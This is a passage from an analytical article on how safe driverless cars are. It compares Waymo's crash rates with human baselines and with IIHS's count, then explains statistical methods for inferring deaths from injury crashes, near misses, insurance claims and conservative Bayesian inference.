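| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 55 | 553 | 90% (87% to 93%) |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 167 | 65% (55% to 74%) |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 68 | 84% (71% to 92%) |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 56 | 87% (74% to 95%) |

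Waymo's injury crash rate varies little between these places, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human baseline varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's advantage therefore tends to appear largest in the cities where it calculates the highest crash rates for human drivers. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 498 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided. Without San Francisco, the reduction in injury crashes is 73%.

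Waymo's reductions in serious-injury crashes in Austin and Atlanta are not statistically significant at the usual two-sided 95% level. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in each city because it had no such crashes there, but human drivers would have had only about 3.6 in Austin and 1.9 in Atlanta. A count of zero is significant only when the expected number is about 3.7 or more.

The size of the reduction also depends on the type of crash. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues sorted crashes into 11 groups in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, and Waymo's current results use the same groups. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404, which accounts for almost half of the total difference of 841. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The reduction in front-to-rear crashes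 was only 48%, from an expected 169 to 88. A car that never runs a red light can avoid most intersection crashes, but it has less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

### The insurance institute's count

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, which has no stake in Waymo's success, used a different method. They took every federal report on a Level 4 vehicle from any company between July 2021 and December 2024. Because companies often file several reports on one crash, they merged the 1,692 reports into 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 incidents that were not on a public road, were not crashes, or happened while a person was driving, and two more whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge.

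That left 736 crashes. The three researchers read the description of each one and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and didn't bear a well-known company's name. They answered yes for 80 and maybe for 79, and counted all 159. The sensors matter because a minor collision can break thousands of dollars' worth of equipment and leave the car needing a tow, which would make the crash look worse than it was.

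Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these crashes. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, which gives a rate ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). This method needs no estimate of how many crashes go unreported to the police, but the result depends on how the researchers interpreted short, partly redacted descriptions that the companies wrote themselves.

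Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the federal reports. These signs appeared in 68% of the crashes they had marked yes, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the noes. They concluded that their count was, if anything, too high, but the percentages don't support that because there were so many noes. Sixteen percent of the 577 noes is about 92 crashes, and adding the yeses and maybes that had such signs gives roughly 180, more than the 159 they counted. Police may be more likely to come when a robotaxi is involved, so this doesn't prove that the count was too low. Even if Waymo's share were too low by the same proportion, the ratio would rise only to about 0.36.

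Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is too uncertain to be of much use, because it comes from only two crashes in 555,000 miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had 1.9. Its interval runs from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Waymo has since driven 38 times as far in Austin, and its own results there show a clear reduction in injuries.

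The low figure for San Francisco may reflect California's records more than the cars' safety. Waymo stopped featuring police-reported crashes on its website in 2025, saying that California's records systematically miss crashes with only property damage. Teoh and colleagues' figures fit that explanation. In San Francisco, 53% of the human drivers' recorded crashes involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, where the police take reports for damage as low as $300. The higher share in San Francisco could mean that minor crashes are missing from the records or that they are rarer there. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human drivers' rate.

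### Why the San Francisco baselines differ fivefold

Waymo puts human drivers' rate in San Francisco at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Both count crashed vehicles, leave out freeways and start from California's police records.

Waymo's correction for under-reporting explains part of the gap. Without it, Waymo's San Francisco baseline would fall from 6.71 to about 4.6. Most of the rest probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole San Francisco urbanized area, which includes Oakland and other nearby places, although Waymo's cars stayed roughly within San Francisco during the study. Waymo used the counties where it operates and weighted the rate towards the streets its cars use. If the weighting raised the San Francisco baseline by 29%, the average in 2024, removing it would lower the figure further, to about 3.5.

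That still leaves an almost threefold gap. Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* points out that dense city streets have far more crashes per mile than suburban ones, but the published figures do not show whether this explains the whole gap. Missed crashes may also contribute, because California's crash records often lack coordinates and Teoh and colleagues had to match crashes to the area by place name. The odd jump in mileage in 2024 also lowered their rate, but not by nearly enough to close the gap.

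The two teams also count Waymo's injuries differently. Waymo includes any alleged injury, which gives a rate of 0.67 per million miles up to June 2026. Teoh and colleagues include only crashes that might have been reported to the police, which gives a rate of 0.31 up to the end of 2024. The next table pairs each count with each baseline.

| Waymo's injury rate | Against Waymo's baseline (6.71) | Against IIHS's baseline (1.27) |
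|---|---|---|
| Waymo's count (0.67) | 90% lower | 47% lower |
| IIHS's count (0.31) | 95% lower | 76% lower |

Both teams find a reduction because even the higher Waymo count is well below the lower human baseline. The 47% reduction comes from a comparison that is unfair to Waymo, because it counts every alleged injury in a Waymo crash but only the police-reported injuries of human drivers across a wider and calmer region. Its interval, 32% to 60%, still excludes zero.

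The size of the reduction depends on the baseline. Waymo's baseline better matches the streets its cars use, while IIHS's is simpler and leaves less room for favourable adjustments. Waymo's interval of 87% to 93% for San Francisco covers only chance variation in a count of 55 crashes, though a reader could easily mistake it for the full uncertainty. Using IIHS's San Francisco baseline in Waymo's results for all five areas would lower the overall injury reduction from 82% to 68%.

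### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that Waymo is evaluating its own safety. However, the company publishes its crash list, mileage by location and baseline data so that others can redo the calculations, and its main papers have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Noah Goodall, a traffic-safety researcher, told Understanding AI that Waymo had "been the best of the companies doing this". IIHS's result is the best answer to the objection, though it covers less than a fifth of the miles Waymo has now driven.

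A more substantial problem is that driverless cars are often empty, while a human-driven car always has someone in it to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues studied, 31 had nobody aboard. Of those 31 crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the Waymo was occupied. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anybody in the crash, inside its car or not, and that airbags go off whether or not the car is empty. Crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes, so empty seats can't explain most of the reduction, though they probably explain some of it. If empty cars had produced injuries as often as occupied ones, Teoh and colleagues would have counted about 40% more crashes with a possible injury. Adding 40% to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would still leave a 75% reduction.

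Whether empty seats are a bias or a benefit depends on the question. Fewer people at risk means fewer people hurt, but Teoh and colleagues point out that robotaxis could cancel this benefit by adding traffic. Waymo answers that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes. That arithmetic is wrong, and in one respect it understates Waymo's case. At 18% of the human injury rate, robotaxis could drive five miles for every human mile they replaced and still cause fewer injury crashes. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a train ride or a walk replaces no human driving, so any crashes on it are extra.

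Other critics want a tougher baseline than the average driver. Waymo says nobody can directly calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Insurance claims do allow a comparison with newer cars, and using that baseline reduced Waymo's advantage by only about two percentage points.

Waymo also declines to say who was at fault, because fault is a legal question, but outsiders have tried to assess it. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reviewed 45 major crashes and attributed most of them to human error. The clearest exception was a mechanical failure, in which a front wheel came off a Waymo in Austin. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of their 64 crashes. They also found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than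 human drivers did. Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often, but the uncertainty interval for that figure just includes no difference. If Waymo's cars do brake in ways that surprise people, the effect would show up in crashes where they are hit from behind, which the totals already include.

Some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete, according to *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026). A crash rate does omit some problems, such as a robotaxi delaying an ambulance without hitting anything. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. But Quartz overstates the similarity when it describes the human drivers as travelling "identical routes". Waymo matches small areas of a city, and within each area its cars and human drivers may use quite different streets at different hours.

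### Companies without a comparable rate

Everything above concerns Waymo, because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

Using crash reports, Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's crashes serious enough that someone might have called the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise may have had more bad crashes per mile, or fewer trivial ones. We cannot tell which without Cruise's mileage on a matching basis. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, so new driving will not answer the question either.

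Tesla publishes crash figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, so the figures reflect the owner's supervision as well as the software. They also include freeway driving, which Waymo's results exclude.

Tesla also gives its results as miles per collision, a form that the RAVE checklist advises against because it distorts comparisons. A gain of 250,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate of a car that starts at 250,000, but cuts the rate by only 25% for one that starts at 750,000.

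Tesla's robotaxis would be a closer match for Waymo's. The service opened in Austin in June 2025, six months after Teoh and colleagues' data end, and at first Tesla put an employee in each car who could intervene. A single mileage total would therefore mix supervised and driverless miles. Calculating a fair crash rate would require counting only the driverless miles, by month and place, and the crashes that happened during them.

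Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require this from every operator. They also want each crash to have one record, injuries to be graded on the KABCO scale, and companies to stop redacting entire crash descriptions. They warn that their own method will not last, because three people cannot keep reading every crash report as the fleets grow.

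## Using lesser crashes and near misses to infer deaths

Luck affects Waymo's count of 183 injury crashes much less than its count of two known fatal ones, so researchers would like to use injury crashes to estimate deaths. Any such estimate depends on a simple identity:

rate of fatal crashes = rate of lesser events × share of those events that kill

A driverless fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers has 82% fewer fatal crashes only if the same share of its injury crashes are fatal as of theirs. With enough driving, analysts can measure how often the fleet has less serious events. But it has had too few deaths for them to measure the share of injury crashes that are fatal, so they tend to use the share for human drivers instead.

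Medical researchers call a stand-in of this kind a surrogate outcome, and some have failed badly. In the late 1980s, doctors in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. More patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. A driving surrogate could also make software look more dangerous when it actually causes fewer deaths. Software that brakes hard for every uncertain shape might get hit from behind more often but kill fewer pedestrians, so its injury rate would rise while its death rate fell.

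### Why the share may differ for a driverless car

Driverless cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. By Waymo's figures, front-to-rear collisions make up 48% of its injury crashes, compared with 17% of those expected of human drivers. Intersection crashes make up 8% instead of 39%, and crashes with pedestrians 4% instead of 9%. Front-to-rear collisions on city streets rarely kill anyone, so Waymo's average injury crash should be less deadly than a human driver's.

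The airbag figures also suggest that Waymo's cars are rarely the vehicles hit hardest in a crash. The company's cars were in 78 crashes that set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, excluding Atlanta, where Waymo gives no separate figure for its own airbags. The Waymo's own airbags went off in 13 of these crashes (17%), while the equivalent share for human drivers is 69%. Many of the Waymos were also empty, so nobody inside them could have been killed.

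But one reason to expect the opposite is that a car that avoids most avoidable crashes is left with the ones it can do little about, and some of those are very violent. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report from Scottsdale, Arizona, in June 2026. A Waymo was waiting at a red light when an SUV crossed two lanes at high speed and hit it from behind, seriously injuring the SUV's driver. In Los Angeles that September, according to The Machine Record, an SUV driving on the wrong side of the road hit a Waymo head-on. In Atlanta in October, a speeding car hit another vehicle and then a Waymo that had stopped to let it pass. In all three crashes, the people reported as seriously hurt were in the speeding vehicle, so better driving by the Waymo could do little for them.

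The choice of surrogate also matters, because Waymo's airbag measure probably misses one of the two known fatal crashes, the motorcycle death in Tempe. Platform Aeronaut's copy of the federal report on that crash lists no airbag deployment in either vehicle.

### What three serious crashes imply about deaths

Serious crashes should be a better surrogate for deaths than injury crashes are, because they are closer in severity to fatal crashes. The calculation in this part is new and is not Waymo's. It starts from Waymo's 3 crashes with a serious injury or worse, one in Phoenix and two in the San Francisco Bay Area. Human drivers would be expected to have about 58.

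When a fleet has had 3 crashes with a serious injury or worse, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the expected number is 7.75. This category includes every fatal crash, so the expected number of fatal crashes is at most 7.75 times the share that are fatal. Human drivers would have had about 6 fatal involvements over the same distance. Waymo's expected number is therefore lower than the human number if the fatal share is less than 6/7.75, or about three quarters.

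This works only because the category includes deaths. As Waymo points out, a technology that turned serious injuries into deaths would look safer if we counted only serious injuries.

The assumption is mild, judging by human crashes. Six of the 58 human involvements were fatal, or about 10%, so Waymo's share would have to be more than seven times the human share for the argument to fail. Nationally, 18% of the people killed or seriously injured on American roads in 2023 died, which is somewhat higher but still far below three quarters.

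Waymo's own crashes are less reassuring. If both known fatal crashes are among Waymo's three serious crashes, the fatal share so far is two thirds. The 95% interval runs from 9% to 99%, so the true share could be three quarters or more. The crashes also fit poorly with the human share. If one in ten of Waymo's serious crashes were fatal, the chance of two or more fatal crashes among three would be only about 3%.

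Estimating Waymo's serious crashes from its injury crashes gives too high a number, whereas estimates of deaths based on serious crashes are too low. If Waymo's injury crashes were as likely to be serious as those of human drivers, about 10 of the 183 should have been serious, and the chance of 3 or fewer would be below 1%.

An undercount of serious crashes would explain both results. A death is hard to overlook, but Waymo's count of serious injuries depends on its own labels and on police reports, so it could omit some. The Scottsdale crash may be an example. It happened in June 2026, and Waymo's total of three has not risen since December 2025, so the total cannot include it. The police may have graded the injury as less than serious, or their report may not have arrived in time.

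The next table shows how the argument weakens as the count rises. The last column uses 4 expected fatal involvements instead of 6, because Waymo drives mostly on slow streets.

| Serious-or-worse crashes | 95% upper bound | Share that kill must be below (6 expected) | Share that kill must be below (4 expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.75 | 77% | 52% |
| 4 | 9.15 | 66% | 44% |
| 5 | 10.51 | 57% | 38% |
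| 8 | 14.43 | 42% | 28% |

Two deaths in eight serious crashes would be a share of 25%, which is unremarkable and below both limits in the bottom row. With three serious crashes and 4 expected deaths, the observed share of two thirds is above the limit of 52%, so the argument fails unless the true share is lower than the observed one.

The two human figures also come from different baselines. Waymo weighted the figure of 58 towards the dense areas where its cars drive, but the figure of 6, from Teoh and colleagues' data, isn't weighted this way. Weighting the fatal rate the same way might raise it, because dense areas have more crashes, or lower it, because traffic there is slower.

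The serious-crash record therefore makes it likely that Waymo has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but it adds less to the direct count of fatal crashes than it first seems to. The two fatal crashes alone already give an upper bound of 6.3, just above the 6 expected. To get a much lower bound, a reviewer has to believe that well below three quarters of serious crashes are fatal, and the evidence for that comes almost entirely from human drivers' crashes.

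### What insurance claims add

Insurance claims are another common substitute, and they do not depend on police reports. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on two studies of liability claims, which are demands for payment from a driver or a robotaxi's operator for damage or injury.

The larger study covered 25 million driverless miles. Waymo had nine property-damage claims where human drivers would have had 78, a reduction of 88%, and two bodily-injury claims where they would have had 26, a reduction of 92%. A new calculation that treats the 26 as exact gives a 95% interval of 72% to 99% for the injury reduction. Compared with cars from the model years 2018 to 2021, whose drivers have fewer claims than average, the reductions were 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury.

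The smaller study found no injury claims in 3.8 million miles, and Waymo describes them as "completely eliminated". At the human rate in the later study, about four would be expected over that distance, so zero was encouraging. But the later study found two claims, which shows that a short run without claims doesn't mean the rate is zero.

NBC Bay Area reported that some traffic safety experts had repeatedly warned against firm comparisons because driverless cars had covered so few miles. A distance of 25 million miles was enough to show a large difference in injury claims. But the warning was right for deaths, since human drivers would be involved in only about 0.5 fatal crashes on average over that distance.

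Liability claims roughly track who was responsible for a crash, which crash counts don't, but this also makes them weak evidence about total deaths. When a speeding driver hits a stopped robotaxi and dies, the robotaxi's operator may face no claim. The human baseline leaves out similar crashes, so the comparison is fair for harm blamed on the driver, but it can't show how many people die in all crashes involving robotaxis. An injury claim may also concern anything from a sore neck to a death, so the share of claims that involve a death is unknown here too.

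### Counting near misses

Near misses are far more common than crashes, and researchers can measure them from video or from a car's own sensors. Two measures are widely used. Time to collision is the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. For a car following another, it is

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

A car 20 metres behind another and gaining on it by 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. The measure is undefined when the gap is not shrinking, so it can miss a driver who follows dangerously close at the same speed as the car ahead.

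Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a patch of road and another arriving there, so it suits situations where paths cross. If a cyclist clears the path of a turning car 0.8 seconds before the car reaches the same spot, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. For both measures, zero means a collision.

Researchers usually call an event a near miss, or conflict, when the measure falls below a threshold such as 1.5 seconds. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that counting such events does not by itself give the probability of a crash. A system that reacts in a tenth of a second may be safe at a distance that would be reckless for a tired human, while a car that keeps large gaps will have few near misses but may still fail to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing. Traffic violations have the same weakness. Robotaxis have illegally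 passed school buses, which is dangerous, but nobody knows how often such a pass leads to a death.

### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Extreme value theory replaces the fixed conversion from near misses to crashes with a statistical model. Hydrologists use the same mathematics to estimate the height of a flood worse than any on record. For driving, the model uses recorded near misses to estimate how often the time to collision would reach zero, meaning a crash.

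*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes a common version called peaks over threshold. Researchers first reverse the sign of each time to collision, so that more dangerous events have higher values. They keep the events beyond a threshold and fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a family of curves that describes how quickly the most extreme values thin out. If the threshold is τ seconds, the probability that a near miss beyond it becomes a crash is

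R = (1 + ξτ/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ is the scale, which describes how widely the near misses spread beyond the threshold, and ξ is the shape, which describes how heavy the tail is. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−τ/σ). When ξ is negative, the tail has an end point, and R is zero if that end point comes before a collision. If researchers see m near misses in t hours, the expected number of crashes in T hours is

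N = m × (T/t) × R

The estimated number of crashes depends heavily on ξ. Suppose, as an invented example, that a camera records 20 near misses in 100 hours at an intersection, with a threshold of 1.5 seconds and a scale of 0.3. If ξ is −0.1, about one near miss in 1,000 becomes a crash, which gives 1.7 crashes a year. If ξ is 0, the estimate is 12 a year, and if ξ is −0.2, it is zero. With only 20 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.2, which is too large to distinguish these three cases.

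A longer recording helps, as does a higher threshold, which includes more events. But if the threshold is too high, the sample includes ordinary driving, which distorts the tail. Choosing the threshold is hard enough that papers are devoted to it, including *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025).

The method has been tested against real crashes. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) describes an early application by Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), who estimated right-angle crashes at urban intersections from post-encroachment times, without using crash records. They then compared their estimates with past crashes at 12 intersections. The estimate fell within the 95% interval from the crash history at seven of them, whereas exact estimates would have done so at about 11. Songchitruksa and Tarko had watched each intersection for only eight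 hours, and calculated that they would need three to six weeks of observation to match the precision of four years of crash records.

That is a fair result for a method that needs weeks instead of years, but it concerns human drivers at ordinary intersections and crashes of every severity. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* reviews later work by Anis and colleagues (2025), who applied extreme value theory to data from autonomous vehicles' sensors in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They estimated crash risk on networks of main roads rather than the safety of the vehicles themselves.

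For a driverless car, the hardest assumption to defend is that the tail is smooth, meaning that crashes are more extreme versions of the near misses. Software may brake firmly whenever the time to collision drops below a set value, which would remove the closest near misses and make the tail look short. The car's deadly crashes might have a different cause, such as a person the sensors never detected, and near misses from ordinary braking would contain no information about those crashes. Even with a correct estimate of the crash rate, researchers would still need to know what share of crashes are fatal.

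### Why disengagements mislead

A disengagement happens when control passes from the automated system to a human driver, either because the system asks for help or the safety driver takes over. Companies testing with safety drivers have many disengagements and few crashes, so miles per disengagement became a popular way to rank the companies. Safety depends on the rate of disengagements multiplied by the share that would otherwise have ended in a crash, and nobody observes that share directly.

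The share of disengagements that would have become crashes depends heavily on the safety driver. Suppose a company has one disengagement per 1,000 miles, and one in 100 would have become a crash. Its safety drivers are preventing one crash per 100,000 miles. If the company tells them to intervene less readily, disengagements might fall to one per 10,000 miles while the share that would have become crashes rises to one in ten. The drivers would still prevent one crash per 100,000 miles, but the company's disengagement rate would look ten times better. Moving the test cars to easier roads can also lower the disengagement rate without any change to the software.

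Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, considered whether a falling trend in disengagements could support a safety claim. They fitted software reliability growth models, which predict future failures from the pace of past ones, to disengagement data. They found the predictions useful for planning a test programme but argued against basing safety decisions on them. Even an accurate forecast of how often drivers will take over does not by itself predict how often people will die. Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel also have no takeovers to count, so the measure is unavailable once the public is exposed to the system without a safety driver.

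California did the most to popularize disengagements as a measure, by requiring companies that test autonomous vehicles there to report them every year. In 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles drafted rules that would replace the annual reports with more specific ones on events such as system failures and hard braking. The department has since issued new regulations for autonomous vehicles, and CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* reports a union's challenge to the part that allows driverless heavy trucks. A report of what failed would help an engineer more than a count of disengagements, but someone would still have to link such failures to crashes before using them to estimate deaths.

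## Combining road miles with earlier evidence of safety

RAND's classical calculation uses no evidence from before a car's first mile on the road. In practice, engineers have already reviewed the design, run the software through simulations and driven earlier versions. Bayesian inference lets an assessor count that evidence alongside the road miles. The assessor begins with a prior, which describes how likely each possible death rate seems before the road test, and updates it with the road record to get a posterior.

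With only two possible rates, the arithmetic is short:

posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of the record at the lower rate ÷ chance of the record at the higher rate)

Suppose an assessor thinks a fleet's death rate is equally likely to be the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles or 80% below it. The fleet then drives 100 million miles without a death. The chance of that is 80% at the lower rate and 34% at the human rate, so the odds in favor of the lower rate rise to 2.4 to 1, and the assessor should be 71% confident in it. An assessor who started out 90% confident in the lower rate should be 96% confident after the same miles.

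### Why the prior matters most when deaths are few

A full prior has to cover every possible death rate, so statisticians often use a standard one meant to express ignorance. The uniform prior treats every probability of a death per mile, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to the ends of that range. With the uniform prior, 95% confidence that a fleet is at least as safe as human drivers requires 275 million miles without a death, the same as with RAND's method. A new calculation with the Jeffreys prior gives 176 million.

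The uniform and Jeffreys priors give closer results as deaths accumulate. In examples from Zhao and colleagues, the uniform prior requires 21% more miles than the Jeffreys prior after one death, but only 1% more after 43, when a reviewer could use either. With no deaths, the result depends heavily on a choice made for mathematical convenience. The uniform prior is also a poor way to represent ignorance, because it implies a 50% chance that the car kills someone on more than half of its miles.

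### Conservative Bayesian inference

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, proposed asking the assessor for much less. They extended conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which engineers had used for systems such as nuclear protection software. The assessor states only two things about X, the unknown probability of a death per mile:

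- with probability θ, X is no higher than an engineering goal, ε
- X is certainly no lower than a floor, p_l, because even perfect software cannot prevent a tyre from bursting

Infinitely many priors fit those two statements. CBI uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim being tested, that X is no higher than some limit p.

The least favourable prior puts all its probability on just two rates, with θ on a rate x₁ that meets the goal and the rest on a rate x₃ that fails the test. After k deaths in n miles, the confidence that X is no higher than p is

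θL₁ / (θL₁ + (1 − θ)L₃), where L = x^k (1 − x)^(n−k)

L₁ and L₃ are the values of L at x₁ and x₃. If there have been no deaths, x₁ equals ε and x₃ equals p (strictly, slightly above it). Safe cars then barely meet the goal and unsafe ones barely fail the test, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart.

In Zhao and colleagues' main example, p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, ε is a hundredth of that, the floor is one death per 10^15 miles, and θ is 0.9. The assessor's starting odds are therefore 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the road record has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.11. Over n death-free miles the odds grow by a factor of e^((p − ε)n), so

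n = ln(2.11) / (p − ε) = 69 million miles

The 69 million miles is a quarter of RAND's 275 million. With θ at 0.1, the requirement rises to 476 million. The table extends the example to other starting beliefs. The 69 and 476 million are from the paper, and the other figures in the table are new calculations from its formula.

| Prior confidence that the goal is met (θ) | Goal 99% below the human rate | Goal 80% below | Goal 50% below |
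|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 476 million | 590 million | 943 million |
| 0.5 | 273 million | 338 million | 540 million |
| 0.8 | 144 million | 179 million | 286 million |
| 0.9 | 69 million | 86 million | 137 million |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No number of miles can support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor has said nothing about how likely such low rates are.

### What a death does to the calculation

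CBI becomes far more demanding than the other methods once people die. Zhao and colleagues considered a fleet that has had 43 deaths and wants to claim, with 95% confidence, a death rate at least 20% below the human one. The standard priors require about 6.4 billion miles. CBI with θ at 0.9 requires 79 billion, or 12 times as many. (It is 16 times RAND's 5 billion, but that figure is for the easier claim of beating the human rate at all.)

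This happens because the least favourable prior changes. An assessor who says that the rate is below ε has not ruled out that it is far below. If safe cars have a death rate near the floor, 43 deaths would be almost impossible for them, so the record is strong evidence for the unsafe rate. Most of the 79 billion miles is therefore due to setting the floor at one death per 10^15 miles. A new calculation with a floor of one per 10^10 miles reduces the total to 22 billion.

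If a fleet had a death just after reaching 95% confidence at 69 million miles, it would need about 1.5 billion more death-free miles to regain that confidence.

Waymo's record shows how much the floor matters. Suppose an assessor had been 90% confident that Waymo's rate of involvement in fatal crashes was at least 80% below the human rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles. These are the new results after two such crashes in 271.3 million miles:

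| Lowest rate the assessor considers possible | Confidence that Waymo beats the human rate |
|---|---|
| 90% below the human rate | 95% |
| 95% below | 87% |
| 99% below | 25% |
| One per 10^15 miles | Almost 0 |

A floor near zero makes little sense here, because the count includes crashes in which someone else drives into a Waymo, and no software can prevent all of those. But the assessor would have to justify the floor with other evidence, because choosing it to fit the two known crashes would mean using them twice.

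### When the software or the territory changes

*How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that any new equipment, software or territory can make past data less predictive. According to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), reviewers tend to respond by either counting all the old evidence or discarding it.

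Zhao and colleagues offered a middle course. The assessor adds one more number, φ, which is the probability that the new version (or the new city) is no more dangerous than the old one. The least favourable prior then has three possibilities:

- both versions just meet the goal, with probability θ + φ − 1
- both versions just fail the test, with probability 1 − θ
- the old version is almost perfect and the new one just fails, with probability 1 − φ

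Death-free miles on the old version make it less likely that both versions fail. But they are no evidence against the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is bad, so only miles on the new version can rule that out.

The table shows how many miles the new version must drive without a death to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. θ is still 0.9, and the goal is still a hundredth of the human rate. The figures for 69 million miles driven by the old version follow the paper, which rounds the last one to 170 million. The other figures are new.

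| Confidence that the new version is no worse (φ) | No old miles | 69 million old miles | 1 billion old miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 million | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 79 million | 19 million | 0 |
| 80% | 194 million | 177 million | 167 million |

If the assessor is certain that the change did no harm, every mile driven by the old version counts in full. If the assessor has 20% doubt, a billion old miles reduce the number of new miles required by only 27 million. Past a certain point, extra old miles slightly increase the number of new miles required, because an extremely long clean record is best explained by an almost perfect old version.

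Ignoring the old version and testing only the new one would take 69 million miles, fewer than in the bottom row, but only if the assessor is already 90% confident that the new version itself meets the goal. An assessor who has evidence for that confidence should use it. Without such evidence, ignoring the old version does not justify using the lower figure.

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extended this reasoning to the "proven in use" arguments common in other industries, where a system gets credit for the record of a related one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied it to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. They measured the record in driving scenarios rather than miles, and set θ at 0.8 for both seasons and φ at 0.9. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the worst-case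 confidence that the car fails in at most one scenario per 1,000 is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 90%, about the same increase as adding 120 failure-free summer scenarios.

The probability φ was set at 0.9 because the share of adverse scenarios fell from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. That fall suggests that summer is easier, but it doesn't justify choosing 0.9 over 0.8 or 0.99, and the result depends on that choice. The analysis also kept the software fixed, with updates left to future work.

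Updates are probably the harder case. Many driverless cars have a separate safety monitor that brakes when it detects danger, and how well it works depends on which kinds of mistake the driving software makes. Retraining the software could remove mistakes that the monitor used to catch and add a few that it misses. The car might then be less safe even though its driving software had improved, so an assessor can't get φ from the software's test scores alone.

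### Growing the fleet as the evidence grows

Companies usually start with a few cars and add more while nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, worked out how fast a company can do this for a given level of risk. They asked how much longer the fleet can probably operate without a mishap caused by its own design, rather than whether the death rate is below some limit. They call this period the confidence horizon.

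In the simplest version, the assessor states a probability that the system has no dangerous design faults. CBI then gives the amount of future mishap-free operation the assessor can be confident in, as a multiple of past operation. An assessor who starts out 92% confident that there are no such faults can be 95% confident that the fleet will complete five times as much operation as it already has without a mishap. A growing fleet reaches that amount sooner. If cars join at a constant rate, a multiple of k in total operation becomes √(k + 1) − 1 in calendar time, so a year without mishaps supports the same confidence for about another year and five months instead of five years.

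Bishop and colleagues also give an example for cars on public roads. The assessor is 80% confident that the accident rate is no higher than one per 100 million kilometres and wants 90% confidence that each stage of testing will pass without a mishap. The multiple is then 3. One car drives for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third, which makes 13 car-months. If the fleet stays at nine cars, the horizon is another 39 car-months, or 4.3 months. The 10% risk of a mishap applies to each stage separately, so over the whole expansion the risk could reach roughly the 20% doubt the assessor started with.

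The method suits a vehicle in a mine or factory better than a robotaxi. For a public-road car, the simple version works only for a short early period, in this example about 100 car-months. It also assumes that the software stays the same or that the company can show each change does no harm. A single mishap eliminates all the confidence gained. This is reasonable for a test fleet, but it makes the method useless for a fleet so large that it will eventually have a fatal crash however safe it is.

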